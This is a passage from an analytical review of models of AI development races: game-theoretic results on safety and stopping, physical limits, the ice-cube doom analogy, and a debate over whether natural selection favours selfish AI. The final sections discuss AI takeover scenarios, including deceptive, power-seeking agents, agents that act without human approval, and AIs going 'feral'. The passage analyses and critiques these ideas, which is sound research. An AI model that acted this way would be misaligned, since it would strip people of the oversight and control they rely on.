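| Unsafe against a safe rival | 120 | 60 | 15 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a 20% risk, unsafe development spreads and leaves the developers better off, with 60 each instead of 50. At 60%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which unsafe development still spreads but leaves the developers worse off, with 30 each instead of 50. At 90%, the game is a stag hunt, and safe development usually takes over.

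Han and colleagues derive two risk thresholds that depend on how fast unsafe developers are. If they are v times as fast as safe ones, unsafe development harms the group when the risk is above 1 − 1/v, but it is still likely to spread when the risk is below 1 − 1/(3v). With v = 1.5, it is both harmful and likely to spread at risks between 33% and 78%.

In part of that range, the game is a stag hunt. At a 70% risk, a developer gets 50 if both are safe and 45 if it alone is unsafe. But in a population that is half safe and half unsafe, safe developers average 25 and unsafe ones about 34. Developers who copy whoever is doing better will therefore tend to become unsafe, even though none could gain by becoming unsafe if all the others were safe.

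In a long race, where the prize is very distant, the income from each round matters more than in a short one, and careful developers usually do better. Han and colleagues find that developers in such races may be too cautious when the risk is low, so more risk-taking would raise their average payoff.

This conclusion depends on whose losses count. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, and a disaster can take away at most a developer's winnings. They also consider disasters that hurt the other developers, which doesn't change the boundaries for short races. But the payoffs leave out people outside the race. If a disaster harmed them too, unsafe development would become socially harmful at a risk lower than 33%.

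#### Networks of competitors

In the original model, any developer may compete with any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) runs the same race on networks in which developers compete only with their neighbours. On a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, the results hardly change. On scale-free networks, where most developers have a few connections and a few hubs have very many, unsafe development becomes much rarer at almost every combination of speed and risk. It becomes rarer still if a developer's neighbours are often connected to one another.

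Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that a regulator might influence a whole industry by focusing on a few well-connected participants. That may be useful advice for an industry with many developers. But their simulated populations have between 100 and 1,024 members, so we can infer little from the result about a race between two states or a handful of leading laboratories, which has hardly enough participants for a few to be much better connected than the rest.

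#### Why Han and colleagues built a model

Han and colleagues say they used a model because there was not yet enough data on the race. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is highly developed and widely used. In the meantime, a model can show which outcomes are possible and what a policy might do under each set of conditions.

The missing data are a good reason to build the model, but they also limit its use. Before regulating, a government would need to know whether the race is short or long, how much speed developers gain by being careless, and how likely a disaster is. Han and colleagues make this point and warn that regulation can reduce welfare under the wrong conditions. Researchers have since had people play the game, which can test the assumption about behaviour but can't measure the risk from advanced AI.

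### The number of competitors

People usually fear that more competitors will mean less care. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, e = 1 and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because extra teams make it more likely that the second-best is close behind the best. But more teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from about 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. In Han and colleagues' model, more competitors widen the range of conditions in which developers choose unsafe development even though safe development would be better for all of them.

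*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models developers who each choose how tightly to restrict their technology. A less restricted product competes better, but loosening restrictions beyond some unknown point causes a catastrophe for everyone. All the products reach the market, so the least restricted one determines the danger. A developer that is stricter than its loosest rival therefore loses customers without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all developers choose the same level of restriction, which depends on the developer that most wants to win.

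Polborn argues that developers have the most reason to loosen their restrictions when there are only two competitors, because in a larger field a slightly stronger product is less likely to change who wins. The published formula supports this only when the value of winning is less than the loss from a catastrophe. If the value of winning is greater, the pressure to loosen restrictions is higher with three competitors than with two.

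*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that resources are scarce, and its results support the usual fear about competition. Firms divide their resources between speed, which gives them a better chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous. Polborn also co-wrote the earlier paper, whose different result probably comes from its assumptions that safety uses up no resources and that nobody gains by finishing sooner.

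Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Below that size, firms can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The same reasoning applied to the fearful government in the previous section, which preferred racing to pausing alone.

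Giving every firm more computing power always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can make AGI more or less dangerous, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety in markets with fewer firms, because developers then have enough for both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in such a market. The economists also find that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too.

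### What survives a change of assumptions

In all these models, the prize puts pressure on safety. Developers take less care when coming second is much worse than winning, when a small lead is more likely to decide the race, or when the final prize is much larger than ordinary income. Each model also has conditions under which competitors take more risk than is best for them as a group, but none implies that they always do.

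In some models, competition can cause too much delay as well as too much haste. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may release AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experiments. A smaller lead can also be safer. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states use a technology before learning how to reduce its risks, the shared danger can fall when a laggard catches up with a very hostile rival.

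| Change | Effect in some models | Where the effect reverses |
|---|---|---|
| More competitors | More danger (Armstrong and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) | Teams know only their own capabilities and ability matters most; or every product reaches the market and a catastrophe outweighs winning (Polborn) |
| Teams that know their own capability also learn their rivals' | More danger when small leads are decisive and enmity is high (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | Luck matters more, or both enmity and µ are low |
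| A larger lead | Less danger (Armstrong and colleagues) | The rivals are very hostile (*Safety Not Guaranteed*) |
| More resources for each firm | More danger in markets above the critical size | The market is below the critical size |
| A more distant prize | Less unsafe development, which helps when the risk is high (Han and colleagues) | The risk is low, so developers may be too cautious |

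## Models of when competitors stop

In most of the previous section's models, developers choose once how careful to be, so they can't watch a rival slow down and then decide whether to follow. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh allow them to do this. The papers were prompted by remarks in 2026 from heads of AI companies, who said they would rather slow down if their rivals did too. In both papers, self-interested firms sometimes stop or slow down without a treaty or a regulator. David Tan, a finance researcher, also treats the race as a question of timing but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that fear of coming second makes rational competitors deploy AGI even when they expect deployment to leave them worse off.

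### How far two firms go

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that develop AI at the same fixed speed until they stop. A firm that stops can't start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster can happen, at a hazard rate that depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, a disaster can no longer happen, and they keep earning from what they have already built.

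Suppose one firm has stopped. If the other continues for another month, it raises all its future profits by some percentage but risks losing all of them. If the month adds 2% to profits and carries a 1% risk, it is worth continuing. The firm should therefore stop when the percentage gain in profits from another month falls to the risk of losing them in that month, called the hazard rate. This stopping point doesn't depend on how much the firm cares about the distant future, because the gain and the loss apply to the same stream of profits.

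The following example is an illustration and doesn't come from the paper. Two firms share a market of fixed size, and we measure their technology in years of development. Each firm's annual profit is

(1 + own) / (2 + own + rival),

so two equally advanced firms get half each. The hazard is a constant 0.1 a year. The proportional gain from advancing is then

(1 + rival) / ((1 + own)(2 + own + rival)).

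Fudenberg and Koh call a firm a monopolist if its rival never leaves the starting point. For a monopolist, this gain falls to 0.1 after about 1.7 years, when the total risk of disaster is 16%. If the two firms advance side by side, the gain takes 4 years to fall to 0.1, and the total risk by then is 33%.

If both firms are rational, know this about each other, and see each other's decisions immediately, the more advanced firm stops between these two points in every equilibrium. It goes at least as far as the monopolist because this example meets the model's assumption that a rival's progress makes a firm's own progress more rewarding in proportion. The last firm to stop therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would. Both firms could stop before 1.7 years only by stopping at the same moment, and then either would gain by continuing a little longer.

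The upper bound is the point where a firm would stop if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to stop. At 4 years, further progress isn't worth the risk even if the rival has stopped. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops at 4 years, its rival will see this and stop too. Each can then stop without losing its position, so neither goes further. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms.

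Neither firm stops sooner because stopping first means losing market share. If one firm stops after a year, its rival continues to about 2.6 years and takes 64% of the market. A very patient firm values an outcome at its final share multiplied by the chance of surviving to enjoy it. Stopping after a year therefore gives it 0.36 × 0.77, or 0.28, while continuing to 4 years alongside its rival gives it 0.5 × 0.67, or 0.34. If both had stopped at the start, each would have had half of the market with no risk.

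Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium, either both firms stop at the upper bound, or one stops early and the other stops later, still short of the bound.

Competition doesn't always add much danger. In one of their examples, two firms use better technology to cut production costs. The parameters imply that a monopolist would accept a 23% risk of disaster and competitors at most 25%, so nearly all the danger comes from how profitable the technology is. In another example, the technology's value and hazard both keep growing, and each firm's share depends on its lead. The firms can stop together after about 3.5 units of time, but by then the chance of disaster has reached 78%, so proving that a race stops doesn't prove that it ends well. If the hazard never catches up with the gain from advancing, there is no upper bound.

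The results also depend on assuming that the danger ends once both firms stop and that neither can restart. If the danger persisted, the firms would compare the gain from advancing with how fast the hazard was growing, so a high but steady hazard would not make either firm stop. Raising the hazard everywhere would prolong the race, because the firms would have less of a future to protect. If firms could restart, the threat of a rival resuming could keep both racing past the upper bound, though similar threats could also support an early stop.

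### When news travels slowly

The upper bound requires each firm to learn immediately that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next model this news as arriving after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses business to its rival, and the danger persists because the rival is still advancing.

If the average delay in news is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although there are also equilibria in which both stop. With faster news, both firms stop eventually, but each would rather stop second and keep the small lead it gains before the news arrives. Fudenberg and Koh describe this as a war of attrition. As news gets faster, the firms gain less by holding out, so they overshoot the upper bound by less.

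In the paper's numerical example, racing forever stops being an equilibrium once the average delay is below 15 units of time, even though the hazard gives a 63% chance of disaster within a single unit. Stopping safely together is worth about 8.5 times as much as racing forever, so a firm will stop even if there is only a small chance that its rival hears in time. Monitoring has to be better when the technology is less dangerous. With a hazard of 0.55 per unit instead of 1, the longest tolerable delay under the paper's formula is 6 units.

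### When firms don't trust each other

Each firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", though a firm that thought disaster was impossible would behave the same way. They study a technology so dangerous that rational firms would stop immediately if each could count on the other to do the same.

Firms can stop together at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Stopping first takes more trust unless news travels very fast. The table uses the paper's parameters and an average delay of two units of time.

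| Chance each firm gives its rival of being rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Nobody stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain |
| 9% to 17% | There is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which nobody ever stops |
| Above 17% | Stopping at once is an equilibrium, and two rational firms become less and less likely to race forever as trust rises |

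With very little trust, if one firm stopped, the other probably wouldn't. With a little more, a rational firm will keep an agreement to stop at a set time but won't stop first. With trust above 17%, stopping first is worth the risk if the rival seems unlikely to do so. At 50% trust, for example, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low because racing is so disastrous in this example. They are also a poor measure of safety. If each firm really has a 50% chance of being rational, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them never stops, and one is enough to cause the disaster.

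More transparency can do harm. A firm that has agreed to stop at a set time may be tempted to keep going until it has seen its rival stop. Waiting protects it against a crazy rival that won't stop, and the sooner it can see the rival stop, the less it loses by waiting. But if both firms wait for proof that the other has stopped, neither stops.

Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, there is an equilibrium in which the firms stop together. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, this equilibrium no longer holds because each firm is tempted to wait, and both race to disaster. Below about 0.56 units, early stopping becomes possible again, but now one firm can stop first, because a rational rival would follow quickly enough to make the gamble worthwhile.

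Better monitoring could therefore make a fragile agreement worse before making it better. With the paper's parameters, this happens only when the chance that a rival is rational is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster news helps throughout. If the chance is below about 5%, even instant news isn't enough.

### When firms can change speed

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can slow down, pause and start again. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between zero and some maximum. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. There is danger only when the leading firm is above the threshold, and the hazard stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above it. If the firm pauses there, the danger remains until the threshold catches up.

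The paper compares firms that race, always going at full speed, with firms that pace each other and try to stay level with the safety threshold. If one pacing firm is ahead, it usually waits for the other to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does.

Suppose that a year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%. Suppose also that safety advances at half the firms' full speed, and that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. These numbers are in the same proportions as those in one of the paper's examples.

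Two firms' profits grow by about 10% a year if both race and by 5% if they pace each other. If the hazard is below 5% a year, the extra growth is worth the risk, and pacing can't last. Either firm could start racing and do at least as well as if both raced, whatever its rival did.

A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, because it loses half of its own 20% growth, or 10 points a year, and the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. If the hazard is above 10% a year, a leader at the threshold would still rather slow down for a while, so both firms racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium. Pacing is an equilibrium at any hazard of 5% or more.

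Racing is therefore the only equilibrium when the hazard is below 5%, racing and pacing are both equilibria between 5% and 10%, and pacing is the only equilibrium above 10%. In general, the boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the fraction of full speed at which safety advances, α is the rate at which a firm's progress raises its own profits, and β is the rate at which it lowers its rival's. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

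In the middle region, as in a stag hunt, neither firm can bring about the better equilibrium by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader whose rival always races gets 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and slightly more, 0.3448, by racing on, so it keeps racing. If the leader expected its rival to start pacing after catching up, it would slow down, so the outcome depends on what the firms believe about each other.

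Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all favour pacing. But if the hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold, a race is still possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms. If the leader starts far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up would be slow and dangerous, so the leader races forever even under the pacing strategy. An agreement to pace is therefore easiest to start before developers get far ahead of safety.

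In Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, each side threatens to accelerate permanently if the other does. The same threat can work here. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary, the threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when both firms do at least as well under pacing as under racing.

However, firms that cooperate for profit won't necessarily choose the safest path. Fudenberg and Koh find that, under some conditions, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. In a disaster, the firms lose only their own profits. If they also cared about everyone else's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain.

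### Models that rivals can't see

AI companies often have stronger models than the ones they have released. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new model stays hidden for a fixed period before its release. A firm can then speed up unnoticed. By the time its rival sees the first sign and starts racing too, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close.

With hidden models, pacing still fails if the hazard is below the lower boundary, and it lasts regardless of the delay if the hazard is above the upper one. Between the two, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 30% a year, pacing can last with a delay of up to about ten months at a hazard of 6%, and up to about six years at 9%. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when pacing is only slightly better than racing.

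Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms may benefit from committing to reveal their progress early, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, work inside the company. Faster news always helps in this model, whereas it can do harm in their other paper. One reason for the difference is that neither firm in this model suspects its rival of being crazy.

The model also assumes that an unreleased system is harmless, which is doubtful. The METR report that Fudenberg and Koh cite on hidden capabilities assesses the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If unreleased systems were dangerous too, a firm would have less to gain by racing in secret, but any disaster it caused could come before its rival knew there was a race.

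### The suicide region

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, asks when two states would deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I. With probability 1 − q, the AGI is safe and the state gets its value, V. Otherwise there is a disaster, which costs both states D. In the simplest version, the state that comes second gets none of the prize. The average payoffs are

- first to deploy: (1 − q)V − qD − I
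- second: −qD

The expected loss from disaster, qD, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Coming first is better whenever (1 − q)V is greater than I, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose that deployment costs 1, the disaster probability is 20%, and a disaster costs 20. Coming first is better than coming second if AGI is worth more than 1.25. But deploying benefits a state on average only if AGI is worth more than 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If AGI is worth 3, for example, the first state to deploy loses 2.6 on average. It deploys anyway because it would lose an average of 4 if its rival deployed instead.

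If the loss from the disaster is 40, the lower edge of the region stays at 1.25 and the upper edge rises to 11.25. A worse disaster therefore doesn't deter anyone, and it widens the range of values at which states deploy at an expected loss. Tan concludes that "warning shots", smaller disasters that reveal the danger, won't stop the race unless they lead governments to change the payoffs.

As in the earlier two-player game, a state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to race. In Tan's model, this reason grows with the cost of a disaster. Suppose a state puts the risk of disaster at 20% if it deploys and 30% if its rival does. If a disaster costs 20, deploying first is worth 2 in reduced risk. This exceeds the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even if the AGI itself were worth nothing.

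Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. A regulator could make developers deposit money that they would lose if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. To match what would be best for both states together, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to one state. Tan admits that a deposit that large is impossible for a global catastrophe. The states could also agree to share the prize. With the original numbers, the second state would need about 44% of it.

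The algebra is correct, but it compares only coming first with coming second, and in both cases a state deploys now. It leaves out the case where neither state deploys. If AGI is worth 3, each state would get 0 if both held back, which is better than losing 2.6.

In a comparison with nuclear weapons, Tan assumes that a state that holds its fire survives, with a payoff of about 0. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only if it gained more than 6.25, which is the upper edge of the suicide region. The region would therefore disappear if holding back in the AI race also meant that nobody deployed.

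So the conclusion requires that if one state waits, the other deploys immediately, in which case waiting brings no safety. But in Tan's model the chance of a safe AGI rises with time spent on safety research, so both states could gain by waiting together. Tan leaves calculating the value of waiting to future research.

### Why the models disagree

| | Fudenberg and Koh, in the version with instant news and full trust | Tan |
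|---|---|---|
| If one side holds back | The other sees it and may stop too | The other deploys |
| What each side decides | At every moment, whether to go a little further | Whether to deploy first or come second |
| What coming second means | A smaller but continuing profit | Little or nothing |
| Effect of a greater danger | The race stops sooner | The race continues, at a greater expected loss |

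The first difference matters most. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states can pause, so they stop if losing control would be bad enough. The large-market firms that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe are more like Tan's states, because staying out doesn't protect them.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that trust each other too little also race to ruin, because a firm that is almost sure its rival will never stop faces much the same choice as the states in Tan's model. The models are therefore compatible. They make predictions for competitors with different beliefs about what a rival will do, but none of them measures what real developers believe.

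Tan's view of the finishing line is harder to reconcile with *Racing to Ruin*. In that paper's model, going slightly further brings only slightly more profit, so a firm that stops a moment before its rival loses very little. But if one last step towards AGI gave the winner lasting control over everyone else, a firm that stopped just short of it could lose everything before it had time to react. Tan expects verification to calm the race while both sides are far from AGI, then to set off a sprint when the side that is behind sees that its rival is about to finish. Tan offers no formal model of this sprint, but Fudenberg and Koh's proof doesn't rule it out, because they assume that profits rise smoothly.

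## Arguments from physics and natural selection

Arguments from physics and natural selection seem firmer than arguments from incentives, because heat flows and species evolve regardless of what anyone wants. Some writers use physics to set limits on what computers can do, some to claim that history runs in one direction, and some merely as an analogy. Only the limits on computers follow directly from physical law.

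### Physical ceilings

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must produce heat. A bit of computer memory holds either a 0 or a 1. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, reduces its possible states from two to one. This lowers its entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what we know about a system, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the memory loses. At temperature T, that takes a heat of at least

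E = kT ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the Landauer limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit erased.

A data centre that draws one gigawatt therefore cannot erase more than about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second at that temperature. Present chips are far from this limit. A chip that draws 1,000 watts and performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second uses 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, enough to erase about 170 million bits at Landauer's limit. The limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that never discarded information could in principle use less energy.

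Landauer's limit rules out some futures, but it can't be used to predict whether two companies far from it will race, because it doesn't change their payoffs. A physical limit affects a race only once competitors are close enough to it that further progress becomes more expensive.

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes a limit that might be closer. Computers turn the electricity they use into heat, and the Earth can lose heat to space only by radiation. Solar and wind power redirect heat that the planet already receives from the Sun, but fossil and nuclear fuels add more heat. Zhu and Zhu argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, waste heat will become the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades.

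This argument depends almost entirely on that condition. As a rough check, suppose the world's data centres draw 50 gigawatts, all from fuel, and that this doubles every two years. After about 29 years, their heat would equal 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which is roughly the warming people now cause by adding carbon dioxide to the air. If the power doubled every five years instead, reaching that level would take about 73 years.

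Zhu and Zhu subtract from the total any heat that AI saves by making the rest of the economy more efficient. They claim, for example, that planning the best routes for the world's 40,000 large ships would take only tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing and save tens of thousands of tons of fuel. They then sketch four paths. Without AI, economic growth eventually exceeds the Earth's limit. With AI, society can keep the savings and release less heat than before, use them for more computing and return to about the old level, or expand until it almost reaches the limit.

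The limit is the same on all four paths. On the three with AI, the result depends on what people do with the savings. Zhu and Zhu expect markets to push people to use them up, because greater efficiency lowers prices and so raises demand (the Jevons paradox). That may well be right, but a claim about markets would need evidence from markets.

### Does the biggest energy user win?

Zhu and Zhu also argue from physics that AI development has a direction. They answer "an unequivocal no" to whether people should halt the growth of AI because, they say, open systems naturally evolve to maximise the flow and dissipation of energy. But in one of their own four paths, society chooses to keep the savings and release less heat, which would be impossible if growth were a physical imperative.

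In 1922, the mathematician Alfred Lotka argued that natural selection favours organisms that capture more energy, and so increases the total flow of energy through living things. He added the condition that some available energy must still be unused. The ecologist Howard Odum later developed Lotka's argument into the maximum power principle.

People who post on AI forums have extended the principle to AI. One version runs as follows:

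1. Total entropy never falls.
2. Living things make it rise faster, because they stay ordered by using up energy from outside.
3. The universe moves towards maximum entropy as quickly as it can.
4. Whatever spreads and uses energy fastest will therefore displace everything else.
5. AI can copy itself faster and more cheaply than any organism.
6. AI will therefore displace humanity.

The second law fixes the direction of change but not its speed, so the third step is not part of it. A full tank of petrol can sit unburned for years, even though burning it would increase entropy. A world whose governments had closed every data centre would be as consistent with the second law as a world that raced.

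The fourth step also requires that the competitors all need the same scarce energy, that whoever gets more of it can use it to push the others out, and that the competitors cannot agree on a limit. None of these premises is a law of physics, and the game-theoretic models were meant to test the last one.

Competition can also reward things other than energy use. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about half the usual time and burned several times as much fuel per passenger, but slower airliners outlasted it. An AI in a data centre also doesn't capture energy for itself, since a company buys the electricity and can switch it off. The forum argument works only if AI systems already control their own energy supply, which is a large part of what it is supposed to prove.

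#### Entropy as an argument against superintelligence

Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, draws nearly the opposite lesson from entropy. In a blog post, *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, he compares today's investment in superintelligence to an imaginary 1925 in which every carmaker promises a car that needs no fuel. He takes inspiration from Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so seems to lower entropy without doing work. One resolution of the puzzle, from Landauer, is that the demon must eventually erase what it has learned about the molecules, which produces heat.

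The post accompanies Lawrence's mathematical paper *The Inaccessible Game* (2025), which is about a system cut off from all observers. In a two-coin example, each coin has one bit of entropy. If the coins always match, the pair also has only one bit, and the missing bit is the correlation between them. Lawrence's rules keep the sum of the separate entropies fixed, at two bits here, while the correlation gradually disappears, until the coins are independent and the pair has two bits of entropy.

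To get equations of motion for his abstract game, Lawrence explicitly postulates that the system maximises its entropy production within these rules. The forum argument relies on the same principle for the whole universe without stating it as an assumption.

Lawrence admits that the work is far from complete, and the comparison with perpetual motion is weak as it stands. A car that needed no fuel would break a law of physics at any speed, but a machine somewhat more intelligent than a person would break no known law, and the human brain runs on about 20 watts. In a footnote, Lawrence narrows his target to a "superintelligence singularity". The comparison works better if he means intelligence that grows without limit, but any limit on intelligence could still be far above human ability.

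### The ice cube

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, and they use physics as an analogy. If you drop an ice cube into a glass of hot water, nobody can predict where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but the ice will almost certainly melt. In much of physics, they write, "we know where almost all paths lead". Quirk's review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes this passage from the introduction.

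*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls such predictions "easy calls". Adler explains in a review that an easy call concerns the equilibrium a system will reach whatever route it takes. The book doesn't attempt "hard calls", such as when superintelligence will arrive, how developers will build it, or what steps it would take to defeat us.

Many observations support the prediction that the ice will melt, and we can also calculate how safe it is. Melting an 18-gram cube takes about 6,000 joules. The ice absorbs this heat at 273 kelvin and gains about 22 joules per kelvin of entropy, while the water at 60°C loses about 18 joules per kelvin by supplying it. The net gain of about 4 joules per kelvin means that the melted arrangements outnumber the frozen ones by a factor of 1 followed by about 10²³ zeros. Nothing steers the molecules towards any particular arrangement as they move, so in practice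 they never form ice again.

If the end of an AI race is easy to predict for the same reason, the argument needs a substitute for that count, such as a count of possible goals. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) quote Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that many goals could make an AI enjoy acting friendly, and that most of them would end badly if the AI pursued them hard. But developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. Barnett and colleagues reply that most possible motives for bringing cookies to the office aren't generous either, yet nobody concludes from this that a colleague who brings cookies is trying to poison people.

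Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI's friendly behaviour is weak evidence of its goals, because developers trained it until it behaved that way. This is a fair reason to distrust the behaviour, but it also makes the count of possible goals less useful. We would need to know which goals training tends to produce, and we can't infer that from how many are possible.

Skill may also make an outcome easier to predict than the steps leading to it. On the book's website, the page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose moves we can't predict even though we can predict that it will beat us. Similarly, as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but its success in getting what it is aiming for becomes easier to predict.

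Stockfish is a better comparison than ice because it wins by adapting to its opponent's moves. But we know that Stockfish's goal is to win, and we have records of its past games. The comparison supports the claim that a superintelligence would win a conflict with us. It is not evidence about what the superintelligence would want or whether competitors would build it.

Even if competition pushes every developer the same way, it is hard to derive a law from this about how an AI race will end, because there are so few competitors that one leader's decision could change the result. An insurer can forecast how many of a million customers will die next year but not whether a particular one will, and a race between two states or a few companies is more like the single customer.

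Ice in hot water also has only one equilibrium, whereas a stag hunt has two, and Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing has two at some levels of hazard. Very pure water below its freezing point would be a closer analogy, because it can stay liquid for a long time and then freeze at a slight disturbance.

Quirk objects that the ice cube analogy makes the prediction sound as certain as a natural law. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less convinced that it certainly would choose to, and thinks nobody should build one either way. The book itself mentions an easy prediction that failed when Vesna Vulović survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her.

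### Selection for selfish AI

Natural selection could push many different AI systems in the same direction, a mechanism the ice analogy lacks. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that it will. He considers selection among the AIs themselves, whereas the evolutionary models of Han and colleagues track how developers behave.

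The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, set out his argument before criticising it. Hendrycks starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin proposed, and argues that AI meets all of them:

- **Variation.** Many AI systems exist, and they differ from one another.
- **Retention.** Developers carry some features of each system over into later ones.
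- **Differential success.** Systems with some features spread more than others.

Natural selection usually produces selfish organisms. Altruism evolves mainly when it helps relatives, or others who will return the favour. Hendrycks thinks neither condition is likely to apply to AI systems far more capable than people. AI can also go through generations much faster than any animal, so its traits could change very quickly.

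Competition among the people who deploy AI drives the process. Companies and governments adopt the most effective agents they can get, and hand them more and more decisions to keep up with rivals. Boudry (2025), in a shorter essay also called *The Selfish Machine*, quotes Hendrycks's prediction that these agents "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses "selfish" broadly in this argument, for any trait that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. For example, an AI counts as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent AIs that are harder to understand, because people lose some control as a result.

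A small advantage is enough for a trait to take over. Suppose 1% of the AI agents in use act without asking for approval, and these agents spread 10% faster in each generation than agents that ask. They will make up half of the total after about 48 generations. If people also remove a fraction r of them in each generation, their share grows only if 1.1 × (1 − r) is greater than 1, which means r must be below about 9%. If their advantage were 100% instead of 10%, people would have to remove half of them in each generation to keep their share from growing. The outcome therefore depends on how strongly people select against the trait compared with how much it helps in competition.

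### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They borrow the idea of "Darwinian spaces" from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations on several scales instead of dividing them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. At the most Darwinian end, each individual inherits its traits from a few parents, changes come in small undirected steps, and nobody chooses which individuals survive. AI development is far from this end because companies borrow ideas from their rivals, engineers redesign systems in large jumps, and, most importantly, people decide which systems to keep.

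Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. His conclusion needs blind selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce, but his premises need only Lewontin's broader definition, which also covers dog breeding. Dogs vary, inherit their traits and differ in how many offspring they leave, as Lewontin's conditions require, but breeders have selected most of them to be friendly and obedient, and prevent dogs that attack people from breeding.

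Boudry and Friederich consider a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. People decided which AI models to develop and release, so GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. This control is a matter of degree and could weaken as AI does more of the work of building its successors. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if people lost control altogether and AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power without supervision, the systems could well become selfish and dangerous.

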